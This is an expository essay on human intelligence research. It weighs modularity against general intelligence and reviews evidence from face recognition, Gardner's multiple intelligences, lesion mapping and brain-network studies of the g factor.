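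Relevance probably explains much of the pattern, and it can be stretched to explain the red-rock results, because people easily understand a rule about something they want to do as a restriction. Sperber and Girotto conclude that nobody has yet properly tested whether people have a system for detecting cheats. But their explanation is also modular, because they attribute judgements of relevance to an evolved module for understanding what other people mean. Kaufman's team found that people with higher *g* do better on every version of the task, so general ability matters whichever explanation is right.

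Evidence from brain damage is also inconclusive. Cosmides and colleagues cite evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about exchange while sparing reasoning about safety precautions. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that such patients have other social difficulties, which suggests damage to something broader than a cheater detector.

### Is every specialised system a module?

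Barrett and Kurzban complain that critics keep attacking Fodor's version of modules, which evolutionary psychologists no longer defend. They define a module as a system specialised for some function, and say that whether it is fast, automatic or encapsulated depends on that function. They compare modules to internet search engines, which can search the whole web but perform only that one function. A reasoning module could likewise draw on a large share of what a person knows.

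The comparison answers Fodor's argument that reasoning must have wide access to information. Fodor also argued that a mind made only of modules would need a general-purpose system to send each problem to the right one. Barrett replies by comparing modules to enzymes. Many kinds of enzyme share the same pool of chemicals in a cell, and each acts only on the molecules that fit it, so nothing has to sort the molecules first.

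This definition is so broad that almost everything counts as a module. Barrett and Kurzban even include the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". The rule applies to any subject, but they call it domain-specific because it accepts only statements in if–then form. Working memory can hold thoughts about faces or quantum mechanics, yet they consider it compatible with modularity because it has specialised subsystems. By this standard, the executive processes that Kovacs and Conway use to explain the general factor would be modules too. Someone could therefore accept massive modularity and still believe in a powerful general ability to reason.

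In *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, Stokes and Bergeron describe the problem as a dilemma. If modules must be encapsulated, evidence that beliefs affect perception counts against them. If they need not be, the theory explains much less. For example, encapsulation explained why the monsters still look unequal after we measure them, but specialisation for vision doesn't explain this.

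Fodor had refused to use the word so loosely. He assumed that the mind has many functional parts, and reserved the name "modularity thesis" for "something more tendentious". Barrett and Kurzban are willing to drop the yes-or-no question and ask instead what information each system accepts and what it does with it. That is a sensible research programme, but it leaves open whether any of those systems is general-purpose.

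#### Are the two sides talking past each other?

Pietraszewski and Wertz think the whole debate rests on a confusion between levels of analysis. A patient with back pain can describe how it feels. A doctor can explain that a nerve whose job is to relay pain is misfiring, or that swelling, which a drug can reduce, is pressing on the nerve. All three descriptions can be true at once. Similarly, we can describe a mind in terms of a person who believes and decides (the intentional level), mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs (the functional level), or brain tissue (the implementational level).

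Pietraszewski and Wertz place Fodor at the intentional level. To call a system encapsulated, he had to contrast it with a place where everything the person knows comes together, which is in effect the person. There is no such place at the functional level, because the person's reasoning is itself the work of many mechanisms, none of which has access to everything. Evolutionary psychologists work at this level, where Pietraszewski and Wertz consider massive modularity "boringly axiomatic". They argue that if evolution built the mind, the mind must consist of evolved mechanisms, along with their by-products and random noise. They recommend dropping the word "module".

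Egeland agrees that people have used the word "module" inconsistently, but denies that this explains the whole dispute. Many writers on both sides use it to mean a system that handles a narrow range of content. They can disagree at the functional level about whether all mental systems are like that, without assuming there is a central person in the mind. The answer doesn't follow from natural selection either, because a broad ability to reason could spread like any other useful trait.

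Egeland has the stronger argument. It is almost self-evident that evolved minds contain evolved mechanisms, but Pietraszewski and Wertz also claim that general-purpose mechanisms are inadequate for real-world problems, and that substantive claim needs evidence.

### Can a mind made of specialists handle new problems?

People fly aircraft and update software, which none of their distant ancestors did. Chiappe and MacDonald argue that specialised modules cannot explain this, because selection can match a response to a problem only if the problem recurs. They think people solve new problems with general-purpose abilities, especially the executive functions of working memory and reasoning by analogy, and that *g* reflects these abilities.

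They also explain why such abilities would have evolved. Pollen records show that over the past million years Europe switched repeatedly and unpredictably between moist forest and cold, dry steppe, and some climatic changes took only decades. These changes kept bringing different problems, so an ability to solve new ones would have been useful again and again. This explanation is plausible, though a changing climate could also have favoured better social learning, which lets people copy whoever has found a solution.

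Barrett and Kurzban reply that modules often deal with new things, since every face we know was once new to us. Sperber distinguishes the inputs a module evolved to handle from the wider range that actually trigger it. Driving, for example, may use systems that evolved for avoiding collisions on foot, and chess may use systems for outwitting rivals. Modules can also combine in new ways. The immune system similarly defeats germs our ancestors never met, although each of its cells recognises only a narrow target.

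In 2012 Chiappe and Gardner answered that we cannot rely on the "lucky coincidence" of a new problem fitting an old module, so we sometimes have to work out a solution. The immune system also supports Barrett and Kurzban's case less than it seems to. Its cells are specialised, but together they can deal with an enormous variety of germs, and a mind built that way would have something close to a general ability.

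The two sides partly agree. Chiappe and MacDonald accept that modules are the best solution to stable, recurring problems. Cosmides and colleagues accept that people have a few general-purpose devices, and Kaufman notes that Cosmides and Tooby wrote of an "improvisational intelligence" for problems that no module fits. They still disagree about how much of human reasoning depends on this improvisational intelligence.

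Scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. There would be no obvious reason for this if different modules did the reasoning in different tests and had nothing in common. But Carruthers allows modules to share parts, and differences between people in those parts could produce the correlations, much as in process overlap theory.

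## Which abilities vary independently of general intelligence?

If a specialised system shared very little with the others, the ability it produced would vary widely among people of similar general intelligence. Face recognition is the best-studied candidate for such an ability outside language.

### How closely does face recognition follow IQ?

Most researchers measure face recognition with the Cambridge Face Memory Test. People study photographs of six unfamiliar men, each from three angles, with the hair hidden. They then pick these men out from sets of three faces, and the task gets harder as the poses and lighting change and visual noise covers the pictures. There are 72 trials, so guessing would give a score of about 24. Fifty students averaged 57.9, according to *Exploring pattern recognition*.

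Wilmer, Germine and Nakayama (2014), in *Face recognition*, report that scores on a face recognition test correlate at 0.60 with ranking faces by their resemblance to a face still in view, and at 0.52 with naming celebrities. But the test shares only 3 per cent of its variance with memory for pairs of words and 7 per cent with memory for abstract art. Its average correlation with IQ across three studies was 0.01, which suggests that face recognition is almost independent of general intelligence.

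A much larger body of data contradicts that last figure. *The association between intelligence and face processing abilities* (Walker, Palermo and colleagues, 2023) pooled the available studies and corrected for measurement error.

| Face skill | Correlation with intelligence | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting that a picture contains a face | 0.20 | 2 | 407 |
| Comparing faces that stay in view | 0.42 | 11 | 2,528 |
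| Remembering faces seen earlier | 0.26 | 23 | 9,062 |

Face memory correlated more strongly with intelligence in studies that used better intelligence tests. In *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication*, Walker, Palermo and Gignac (2025) then tested 253 adults from the general public and found that face memory correlated with *g* at 0.31 (margin of error 0.15 to 0.47).

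Face memory is not fully independent of *g*, but the link is weak. Their correlation of 0.31 means they share about 10 per cent of their variance, whereas an ordinary vocabulary or reasoning test shares about half of its variance with *g*. If both abilities follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3, about 40 per cent of people with below-average intelligence will have above-average face memory, compared with 20 per cent at a correlation of 0.8.

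### Why a low correlation can mislead

Many studies of face recognition use university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general public does. If two abilities correlate at 0.30 in the whole population, they will correlate at only about half that in a group whose IQs are half as spread out. Wilmer and colleagues corrected for this, but the correction scales up the correlation a study found, so one that came out near zero by chance will stay near zero.

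Unreliable tests also lower correlations. In the 2025 study, face memory correlated at 0.12 with a short test of visual working memory, which had a reliability of only 0.54. Spearman's correction for measurement error raises the correlation to 0.18.

When samples are small, researchers may also treat a correlation that is not statistically significant as zero. *Face individual identity recognition* concludes that face memory is not linked to general intelligence, after finding correlations of 0.11 in 69 non-autistic adults and 0.20 in 74 autistic adults. But the margins of error run from −0.12 to 0.34 and from −0.06 to 0.42, so both results are compatible with the pooled figure of 0.26.

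Psychologists have also made the opposite mistake, blaming a test for weak correlations when it was measuring a separate ability. Wilmer and colleagues describe two cases. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test, from the late 1920s, included a task in which people learned the names of twelve faces. Scores on this task had an average correlation of only 0.22 with scores on the other parts of the test. The psychologist who first validated the test suggested that recognising faces was "relatively independent of pure 'brains'", but critics saw the weak correlations as a fault, and researchers soon abandoned the test. A face recognition task added to the Wechsler Memory Scale in 1997 also correlated weakly with the rest of the scale, and the publishers dropped the task from the next edition.

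These cases support the suspicion that test makers remove tests that don't fit the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among tests of mental ability. Researchers can distinguish a good test of a separate ability from a bad test by checking whether it correlates with other tests of the same ability. Almost no one did this for face recognition until the Cambridge test appeared.

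### Do separate genes affect face recognition?

*Human face recognition ability is specific and highly heritable* (Wilmer, Germine and colleagues, 2010) reports that twins' scores on the Cambridge test correlated at 0.70 in identical pairs and 0.29 in fraternal pairs, which points to a strong genetic influence. The correlation for identical twins is about as high as it could be, because the same people's scores on two occasions also correlate at 0.70, according to *Individual Differences in Holistic Processing Predict the Own-Race Advantage in Recognition Memory*.

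One twin study had only 164 identical and 125 fraternal pairs, too few to measure precisely how far the same genes affect face recognition and intelligence. *Genetic specificity of face recognition* (Shakeshaft and Plomin, 2015) tested a larger sample of 2,149 twins. *New genetic evidence suggests face recognition is a very special human skill* (Jarrett, 2015) reports that genetic differences accounted for 61 per cent of the variance in this sample's face recognition, but only a tenth of that genetic influence also affected general ability. This implies a genetic correlation of about 0.3 between face recognition and general ability, well below the average of 0.53 among the UK Biobank tests.

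Face recognition is therefore an exception to the usual finding that the same genes affect many mental abilities. Memory for cars may be another, since Shakeshaft and Plomin found that the genetic influences on it were also mostly separate from those on general ability. They suggested that their two tests of general ability, a vocabulary test and a pattern puzzle, might have been too narrow to capture all of it. If so, the true genetic overlap between face recognition and general ability could be larger than a tenth.

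### People who cannot recognise faces

People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, may fail to recognise even close friends by their faces. Brain damage can cause the condition, but some people have it all their lives without any known injury. The neurologist Oliver Sacks, who wrote many successful books, was one of them.

Walker and colleagues estimate that 2 to 3 per cent of adults have lifelong prosopagnosia. That figure partly follows from the definition. Diagnosis usually requires a score about two standard deviations below average on a face memory test, and about 2 per cent of people will score that low on any test whose scores follow a bell curve. Some people diagnosed with prosopagnosia may therefore be at the low end of normal variation rather than having a distinct disorder.

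Prosopagnosia, a difficulty in recognising faces, can be quite specific. *Familial Transmission of Developmental Prosopagnosia* (2024) describes five adult siblings, three of whom met the criteria for prosopagnosia, and a pair of identical twins who both met them. The researchers found no sign that any of the seven had trouble recognising objects.

The reverse pattern also exists. Morris Moscovitch, Gordon Winocur and Marlene Behrmann (1997) carried out 19 experiments on a person who recognised faces normally but could not recognise objects by sight and had difficulty reading (cited in Yovel, Wilmer and Duchaine, 2014, *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?*).

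This is a double dissociation between faces and objects, but it doesn't tell us how closely the two abilities are related in most people. A person can lose either arm and keep the other, yet people with a strong left arm nearly always have a strong right one. Memory for faces and memory for cars are much less closely related than the strength of the two arms, but they do correlate, at 0.29 in the twins and 0.38 in the 2025 study.

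### Music, savant skills and reading other minds

People with musical deafness, or congenital amusia, have lifelong difficulty recognising tunes or noticing wrong notes, although their hearing is normal. They can be as intelligent as anyone else, so musical ability can be impaired when general intelligence is not. It is less clear whether musical ability varies independently in the rest of the population. Musical talent correlated with skill in mathematics among Spearman's schoolboys, but *Beyond g* reports that tests of musical ability did not correlate significantly with general ability among 200 people. A sample of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about one time in five, and one of 0.1 most of the time. Musical ability could be fully independent of *g*, but a weak link is at least as likely.

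Savants have one skill far above their general level of ability. For example, some people with an intellectual disability can name the day of the week for almost any date, or play a piece of music after hearing it once. A correlation between date calculation and IQ across the population would mean little, since hardly anyone has learned to calculate dates. Savants show that a person can be exceptional at some skills without high general intelligence. But these skills may be only partly independent of it, because more intelligent savants could still be better at the same skill than less intelligent ones.

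Recognising emotions from facial expressions is one part of working out what other people feel, want or believe. It correlates with intelligence at 0.19 in a meta-analysis that Walker and colleagues cite. Tests of this skill are often unreliable, which lowers the measured correlation. If the emotion tests had a reliability of 0.62, a figure from one of the studies, and the intelligence tests had one of 0.90, the corrected correlation would be about 0.25. Emotion recognition is therefore also only partly independent of intelligence, and tasks that involve reasoning about someone's beliefs might correlate more strongly with *g*.

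Other evidence also suggests that differences in social ability are not just differences in intelligence. In the 2025 study, people who reported more trouble with nonverbal communication, such as reading others' intentions, did worse on the face tests. The association was −0.45 after the researchers controlled for *g* and memory for cars. These people did not score significantly lower on *g*.

### General factors within vision

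An ability that is partly separate from *g* can still be broad. Psychologists have found one such ability, a general factor for telling similar-looking objects apart, which they call *o*. *Object recognition ability predicts episodic location memory, enhanced by meaningfulness* (Gronau, Smithson and Gauthier, 2026) explains that researchers usually measure *o* with unfamiliar objects, so that a birdwatcher's knowledge of birds, for example, does not affect the result. But tests with familiar objects, such as birds and planes, appear to measure the same factor.

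*Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images* (2023) reports that two tests of *o*, the general ability to recognise objects, may correlate at only 0.3 to 0.4 because they use different objects and tasks. But the combined score on two tests correlates at about 0.8 with a score based on six. So a correlation of 0.3 between two single tests is poor evidence that they measure separate abilities.

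*Using scene proximity judgments to study food-specific recognition ability* (2026) reports that *o*, a general ability to recognise objects, accounts for differences in visual performance that general intelligence does not. It also describes a narrower ability to recognise musical notation. Among people with musical experience, scores on several tests of this ability still correlated after researchers controlled for *o* and other general abilities, probably because of practice with notation.

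Another broad visual ability is harder to separate from *g*. *A Common Ensemble Perception Factor for Objects and Faces* tested how well people judge a whole group at a glance, such as the average expression of several faces. Skill with groups of faces correlated perfectly with skill with groups of objects, and both overlapped so much with *g* that the statistical models could not properly separate them from it.

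Face skills have a general factor too. In the 2025 study, scores for detecting faces, comparing them, remembering them and recognising their expressions all correlated with one another, at 0.26 to 0.48. The face factor loaded 0.49 on *g*, lower than the study's four ordinary abilities, which included vocabulary and spatial ability and loaded between 0.61 and 0.79. Walker and colleagues suggest treating face processing as one of the broad abilities below *g* in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy.

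But the face factor, like *g*, need not be a single capacity. Walker and colleagues also tried a model without a face factor, in which detecting faces helps people compare them, comparing them helps people remember them, and remembering them helps people recognise expressions. This model fitted the scores nearly as well.

### Are there eight intelligences?

The psychologist Howard Gardner made the best-known case for separate abilities in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He now lists eight intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (control of movement), interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist (telling apart plants, animals and other natural things). *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory* (Gardner and Moran, 2006) calls the eight "relatively independent" and describes the theory as a middle way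 between countless perceptual modules and one all-purpose intelligence.

Gardner's list of intelligences leaves out face recognition, an ability with some of the best evidence of independence from general intelligence. He requires an intelligence to include problem-solving skills that a culture values, and he decided that recognising faces did not qualify.

The musical results come from a direct test of the theory that Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon published in 2006. They gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate test of general ability. For most of the intelligences, at least one test was nonverbal, so skill with words could not easily explain all the correlations.

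All the purely cognitive tests correlated with general ability, and the whole set yielded a large general factor. The exceptions to this pattern were the musical and bodily-kinaesthetic tests and one of the two intrapersonal tests. A mathematical reasoning test and a classification task for naturalist intelligence had the highest loadings on the general factor. These results fit a general factor with some partly or wholly independent abilities far better than they fit eight independent intelligences.

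Gardner replied in the same journal, and that year he and Moran set out his general objections to such research in an answer to another critic, Lynn Waterhouse. They argued that a fair test must measure each intelligence in its natural setting, for example through movement or social interaction, rather than with pencil and paper. This is reasonable, because if every test rewards people who are good at following written instructions and solving puzzles, the scores will correlate partly for that reason. That could also explain why the musical and bodily-kinaesthetic tests were among the exceptions. But Gardner had decided not to take a direct part in testing, so the theory still lacked a large study with fair tests that might have answered Visser's results.

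Gardner and Moran also argued that correlations between the intelligences would not refute the theory, because they might reflect the way the intelligences interact. They suggested that some people have a "searchlight" profile, with several intelligences of similar strength, and others a "laserlike" profile, with one or two that dominate. But even profiles would make scores correlate across people only if those people also differed in overall level, with some good at everything and others poor at everything. *g* measures this overall difference. If the theory is compatible with both high and low correlations, it predicts very little about test scores. Gardner calls the theory "a work of synthesis rather than of science" in *The "Science" of Human Intelligence* (MI Oasis, 2024).

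Gardner's case is stronger as a claim about how an individual mind is organised. In *The Dissociation between Linguistic Intelligence and Logical-Mathematical Intelligence* (2026), he points to people with severe aphasia who can still work out the rule behind a series of numbers. If the finding holds up, language and logic depend on at least partly separate systems, as he proposed in 1983. But both abilities correlated with general ability in Visser's data.

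## Is there a brain system for general intelligence?

Some parts of the brain become more active when a task gets harder, whether the task involves words, numbers or shapes. The Cambridge neuroscientist John Duncan calls them the multiple-demand network, and they are the best-known candidate for a brain system behind general intelligence. If people who score high on intelligence tests have a better version of this network, it may be the physical basis of psychological *g*. But other researchers attribute *g* to several separate networks, or to the wiring of the whole brain.

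### The multiple-demand network

The network consists of patches on both sides of the brain. The main ones lie on the outer surface of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, and along a groove in the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the head. Smaller patches lie in the insula, a fold of cortex behind the temples, and on the inner surface where the two halves of the brain face each other.

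Researchers find the network with functional MRI, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They scan people doing an easy and a hard version of the same task, then subtract the activity in the easy version from the activity in the hard one to find the regions that respond to difficulty. They need more than one task, because a region that responds only to hard arithmetic may be specialised for numbers. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* (Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan, 2017) used a map based on seven tasks and 40 people. Not every kind of reasoning engages the network. Judging logical syllogisms, for example, does not seem to.

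In 2000 Duncan and his colleagues looked more directly for the regions behind *g*. They used PET, an older scanning method that follows a radioactive tracer, to compare tasks that load highly on *g* with similar tasks that load weakly. If high loadings come from using many elements scattered across the brain, as in the simplest form of Thomson's theory, the high-loading tasks should have activated areas all over the brain. Instead they mainly activated the sides of the frontal lobes, whether the problems were verbal or spatial. This fits the idea of a single capacity, but it fits process overlap theory equally well, since the shared elements in that theory are executive processes. Tasks with high loadings also tend to be harder, so it is hard to tell whether these areas were responding to *g* or to difficulty.

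Duncan thinks the network divides a complex task into steps and selects the information that each step needs. Someone following a new recipe, for example, has to attend to the oven temperature now and ignore the icing instructions until later. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes a failure of this process that Duncan's group calls goal neglect, in which some patients with major frontal lobe damage understand a rule but do not follow it. The paper also reports that neurons in similar regions of the monkey brain change what they respond to as the animal moves from one step of a task to the next.

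Tschentscher and colleagues tested this account on 36 adults. Before each run, participants memorised either two or four rules, each linking a shape to a picture. After seeing a shape, they had to press a key whenever the linked picture appeared. Only one rule applied at a time, for about half a minute, so the extra rules should have made no difference to someone who could set them aside.

People in the half of the group with lower fluid intelligence (an average IQ of 95, compared with 122 in the other half) did miss more pictures when they had learned four rules, although everyone could recite the rules before and after each run. Their multiple-demand networks also responded more weakly to the pictures that mattered in those runs. This weaker response was not simply due to missed pictures, because the researchers left out errors.

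The result fits Duncan's account, and the researchers had predicted it, but the sample was small and people missed only 1 to 4 per cent of the pictures. The network also responded less in the harder runs, which complicates the idea that more difficulty means more activity. In Duncan's account, this happens because the extra rules blur the focus on the one that applies, but it means that we cannot tell how well the network is working from its activity alone.

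Larger studies have looked for a link between brain activity and intelligence across people. Moataz Assem and colleagues reported in 2020 that people whose multiple-demand regions responded more strongly did better on tests of working memory and fluid intelligence. In *Neural Contributions to Reduced Fluid Intelligence across the Adult Lifespan*, Mitchell, Mousley and colleagues (2023) asked whether the multiple-demand network could help explain why older adults have lower fluid intelligence. They scanned 252 people aged 20 to 90 who were looking for the odd one out among four panels. Some puzzles were trivial and others hard, and the researchers measured the brain response as the difference in activity between the two. Participants had taken a separate test of fluid intelligence an average of 1.4 years earlier.

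The analysis divides the effect of age into two parts:

total effect of age = direct effect + (*a* × *b*)

Here *a* is how much the brain response changes with age, and *b* is how much fluid intelligence changes with the brain response among people of the same age. Suppose, for example, that each decade lowers fluid intelligence by 5 points and the brain response by 0.2 units, and that among people of the same age, each additional unit of response goes with 5 more points of fluid intelligence. The change in brain response then accounts for 0.2 × 5 = 1 of the 5 points lost per decade, but not the other 4.

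Mitchell and colleagues found that the response of frontal and parietal regions accounted for part of the age difference. This was true of regions that become more active with difficulty, but not of those that become less active. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but the analysis would give the same result if the causation ran the other way. An older person who finds the hard puzzles impossible may stop trying, and the network would then respond weakly because the reasoning had failed. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of analysis cannot establish causes by itself, and they needed extra assumptions to estimate the direction.

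### What happens when the network is damaged?

Brain damage gives more direct evidence of what a region does. If people reason worse after losing part of the network, but not after losing a similar amount of tissue elsewhere, then reasoning probably depends on the network.

A low score alone does not show a loss, because the patient may have scored low before the injury. In *Fluid intelligence after brain damage*, Woolgar, Bor and colleagues (2007) therefore compared each patient's measured IQ with an estimate of their IQ before the injury. Psychologists usually base such estimates on skills that tend to survive brain damage, such as reading irregular words aloud. In the group's 2010 results from 80 patients, damage to the multiple-demand regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage outside them did not. Patients with more damage to these regions tended to have a greater loss.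 The group later found no comparable effect from damage to the neighbouring language areas.

In *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), Jan Gläscher, Ralph Adolphs and their colleagues tested whether *g* itself depends on particular brain areas. They calculated *g* for 241 people with brain damage from a battery of tests. Then they divided the brain into small cubes and, for each cube, compared the *g* of patients who had damage there with that of patients who did not. Low *g* was associated with damage to a limited set of places. Adolphs said in an announcement from Caltech that general intelligence could instead have depended on how the whole brain functions, and not on any specific areas.

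Other researchers have drawn similar maps, which overlap only in part. Barbey, Colom and colleagues studied 182 patients in *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*. Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) gave 23 tests to 473 patients in *Cognition disconnected*. Lisa Cipolotti and her colleagues mapped fluid intelligence in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, and Neuroscience News describes their results in *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*.

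| Study | What it measured | Where damage mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Woolgar and colleagues, 2010 results | Loss of fluid intelligence | Multiple-demand regions in the frontal and parietal lobes |
| Cipolotti and colleagues | Fluid intelligence | Mainly the right frontal lobe |
| Gläscher and colleagues | *g* | Frontal and parietal areas, including the left frontal pole, and the fibres connecting them |
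| Barbey and colleagues | *g* | Left frontal and parietal areas, and connecting fibres |
| Sozer and colleagues | *g* | The area where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and the fibres beneath it |

*g* generally maps to the left side of the brain, where most people's language areas are. One explanation is that the batteries include many verbal tests. A stroke that damages language will lower all of those scores, and the shared drop will appear in the factor analysis as a drop in *g*. Woolgar's measure was less susceptible to this problem because it assessed fluid reasoning.

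Sozer and colleagues doubt that language is the whole explanation. Their battery had about as many visual tests as verbal ones, and language mapped to partly different brain areas once they separated it from *g*. But they warn that the multiple-demand and language networks lie so close together that a small injury can affect both. They consider the question open.

Damage to connecting fibres may be another explanation. A small injury to a bundle of fibres can cut off several distant regions from each other. Many test scores would then fall together even if none of those regions were a centre of general intelligence. Strokes also follow blood vessels, so they tend to destroy neighbouring areas together even if those areas do unrelated jobs. A general factor calculated from patients' test scores therefore partly reflects which areas get damaged together.

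Woolgar's team started with regions that scans had already linked to hard tasks and tested whether damage there mattered, while Gläscher's team searched the whole brain. A whole-brain search can reveal unexpected regions, but it requires stricter statistics because thousands of comparisons will produce some false alarms. The left-sided maps are not fully independent, since the patients in the Gläscher and Sozer studies came from the same registry in Iowa.

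The differences also matter for patient care. Sozer's team describe two patients who did badly on spatial tests. One had damage on the right side of the brain and average *g*. The other had damage on the left side and had low spatial scores only because of low *g*. A doctor who looked only at the spatial scores would think the two had the same problem.

The lesion studies are good evidence that reasoning depends on some parts of the brain much more than on others, but weaker evidence for a single capacity. Each patch of the multiple-demand network could have a different function, and losing any of them could still lower scores on many tests. This would happen if the same executive processes limited performance on all those tests.

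### Do several networks together produce *g*?

Adam Hampshire and his colleagues think the general factor comes from tasks that use more than one brain network. *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (Hampshire, Highfield and colleagues, 2012) compared two sets of factors. The first came from people's scores and showed which tasks the same people tended to do well. The second came from brain scans and showed which tasks activated the same regions. The two sets matched, and the researchers concluded that intelligence has several components, each with its own brain network and its own capacity.

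Their explanation of *g* is a version of sampling theory with brain networks in place of Thomson's bonds. Suppose that people differ in a memory network and a reasoning network, and that being good at one does not predict being good at the other. Differences in the memory network account for 90 per cent of the variance in a digit task and differences in the reasoning network for 10 per cent. For a puzzle task the figures are the other way round. The correlation between the tasks is then

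*r* = √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6

So even tasks that rely overwhelmingly on different networks can correlate strongly. If half the variance in each test came from error or skills specific to that test, the correlation would still be 0.3. Hampshire's team ran simulations based on how much each real task activated each network, and found that the tasks' overlapping use of networks could account for the general factor.

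Richard Haier and four colleagues objected to how Hampshire's team had used factor analysis, to poor sampling and to a restricted range of ability (Haier, Karama and colleagues, 2014, *Yes, but flaws remain*). A restricted range would make *g* look less important than it is in the whole population. Two of the critics, Haier and Rex Jung, had proposed the rival parieto-frontal integration theory, in which general intelligence depends on how well frontal and parietal regions combine different kinds of processing.

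The objection to the factor analysis is more serious. An analyst can always set the axes at right angles, as Thurstone did at first, and the resulting components will be uncorrelated whatever the tests measure. Hampshire and Owen (2014), in *RE: Comment about 'Fractionating Human Intelligence'*, answered that they had set out to discover whether the dimensions on which people differ match the way the brain is organised. A match would be a reason to prefer one set of axes to another, which test scores alone cannot provide.

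Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and Beth Visser defended the standard hierarchy, with *g* at the top, against a model in which tests blend unrelated abilities. Hampshire, Parkin and colleagues replied in *Brief response to Ashton and colleagues regarding Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2014) that Ashton's team had conceded the important point that brain scans give a relatively unambiguous measure of how far tasks use several networks at once.

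That concession does not settle the matter, because Hampshire's explanation also requires that people with a good memory network be no more likely than others to have a good reasoning network. Scans showing that most people use both networks for a puzzle do not establish this. If the two capacities correlate across people, tasks that use both networks will add to the general factor without being its only source.

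Hampshire's team tried to confirm that the components are independent by showing that they relate differently to answers on a questionnaire. These differences show that the components are not identical, but they could still correlate. A stronger test would use tasks that each engage only one network, and see whether people's scores on them correlate. Such tasks may be impossible to design, since almost any test requires people to remember the instructions and pay attention.

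### Does the organisation of the whole brain matter?

Aron Barbey, whose lesion study linked *g* to the left side of the brain, later proposed that no single region or network produces it. His *Network Neuroscience Theory of Human Intelligence* (2017) attributes *g* to how all the brain's networks are connected and how flexibly they can reorganise.

The theory relies on small-world networks, which have many links between neighbours and a few long-distance ones. If twelve villages lie on a circular road, each linked only to its two neighbours, the average journey covers 3.3 stretches of road. Adding one road straight across the circle lowers the average to 2.7, because journeys between many other villages can use it too. Researchers calculate the same average for brain regions, and call a brain more efficient if signals need to cross fewer links. Connecting every region to every other would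 be more efficient still, but it would take far too much energy.

Ramsey Wilcox, Barbey and two colleagues tested the theory in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), using 831 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large American collection of brain scans. They also checked their findings in another 145 people. Petrova (2026), in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*, explains that they combined scans of the fibres between regions with scans of activity at rest. All four of their predictions held:

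- Connections across the whole brain predicted *g* better than connections within any one network.
- In people with higher *g*, the links that predicted it included weak ones that covered long distances.
- Higher *g* went with regions that are well placed to push the brain into patterns of activity that it does not easily reach.
- Higher *g* also went with a more small-world organisation.

Another study seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in the same month. *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and their colleagues analysed resting brain scans of 5,937 children aged 9 and 10 and 847 adults. They calculated nine measures of the whole brain, including efficiency and small-worldness, and found that none had a meaningful relationship with general ability, even in combination. But measures of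 how individual regions connect to the rest of the brain did predict general ability, and 15 of 16 were statistically significant in the children.

The adults in Molloy's study also came from the Human Connectome Project. The project scanned only about 1,200 people, so more than 400 must have been in both studies. A difference between the samples is therefore unlikely to explain why the studies disagree.

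The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Wilcox's best model gave separate weights to connections all over the brain. Molloy's did the same with more than 87,000 connections, and it too predicted general ability better than anything simpler. Both teams found that the useful information is widely spread. They disagree about whether a single number summarising the brain's overall organisation, as opposed to a model that weights connections separately, captures any of it.

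On that question, earlier studies of resting activity support Molloy. In *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence*, Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024) found no link between *g* and either efficiency or small-worldness in four data sets with over 2,000 people. In *Intelligence is associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks*, Hilger, Ekman and colleagues (2017) found that intelligence was unrelated to the number or size of modules in a brain's network. (A module here is a cluster of closely connected regions, not a mental module.) Like Molloy, they found links between intelligence and the connections of particular regions. But in Metzen's data the regional results did not replicate well from one data set to another, so it is too early to say which regions matter.

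Wilcox's team also used the brain's physical fibres, which may contain information that resting activity does not. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* examined the fibres of nearly 39,000 people and found associations with *g* that approached 0.3, about as strong as the association between *g* and brain size. That still leaves about 90 per cent of the variance in *g* unexplained, and more or healthier fibres do not necessarily form a small-world arrangement. The evidence is fairly strong that overall efficiency at rest does not predict *g*, but other groups need to test whether the small-world arrangement of fibres does.

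It is also unclear how regions with unusual control over the brain's activity relate to intelligence. *Structural and dynamic functional controllability* examined several measures of this control and found that they overlap too much to link each one to a distinct kind of intelligence.

The brain may also be organised differently when people solve problems than when they rest. *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* reports that, in scans taken during an intelligence test, people's scores were related to how widely certain frontal and parietal regions connected with other networks. The connections of those regions also changed the most between rest and the test. This suggests that frontal and parietal regions can have a special role even if they work by coordinating the rest of the brain.

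### What can a prediction from brain scans show?

A brain connection can help to predict *g* without being involved in reasoning. A small-world organisation could also be essential for thinking but not predict people's scores, if it hardly varies between healthy people. So even if Molloy is right about how people differ, that would not rule out Barbey's account of how brains work.

Wilcox makes a related distinction in an interview, Our Narratives' *Ramsey Wilcox*. He compares the brain's organisation to the pipes in a house, which determine where water can go, and executive control to the taps, which determine where it does go. On this view, the multiple-demand network could still control reasoning even if no single network accounts for *g*. He also stresses that the study's results are correlations. The brain's wiring could be partly a result of intellectual activity, such as years of study.

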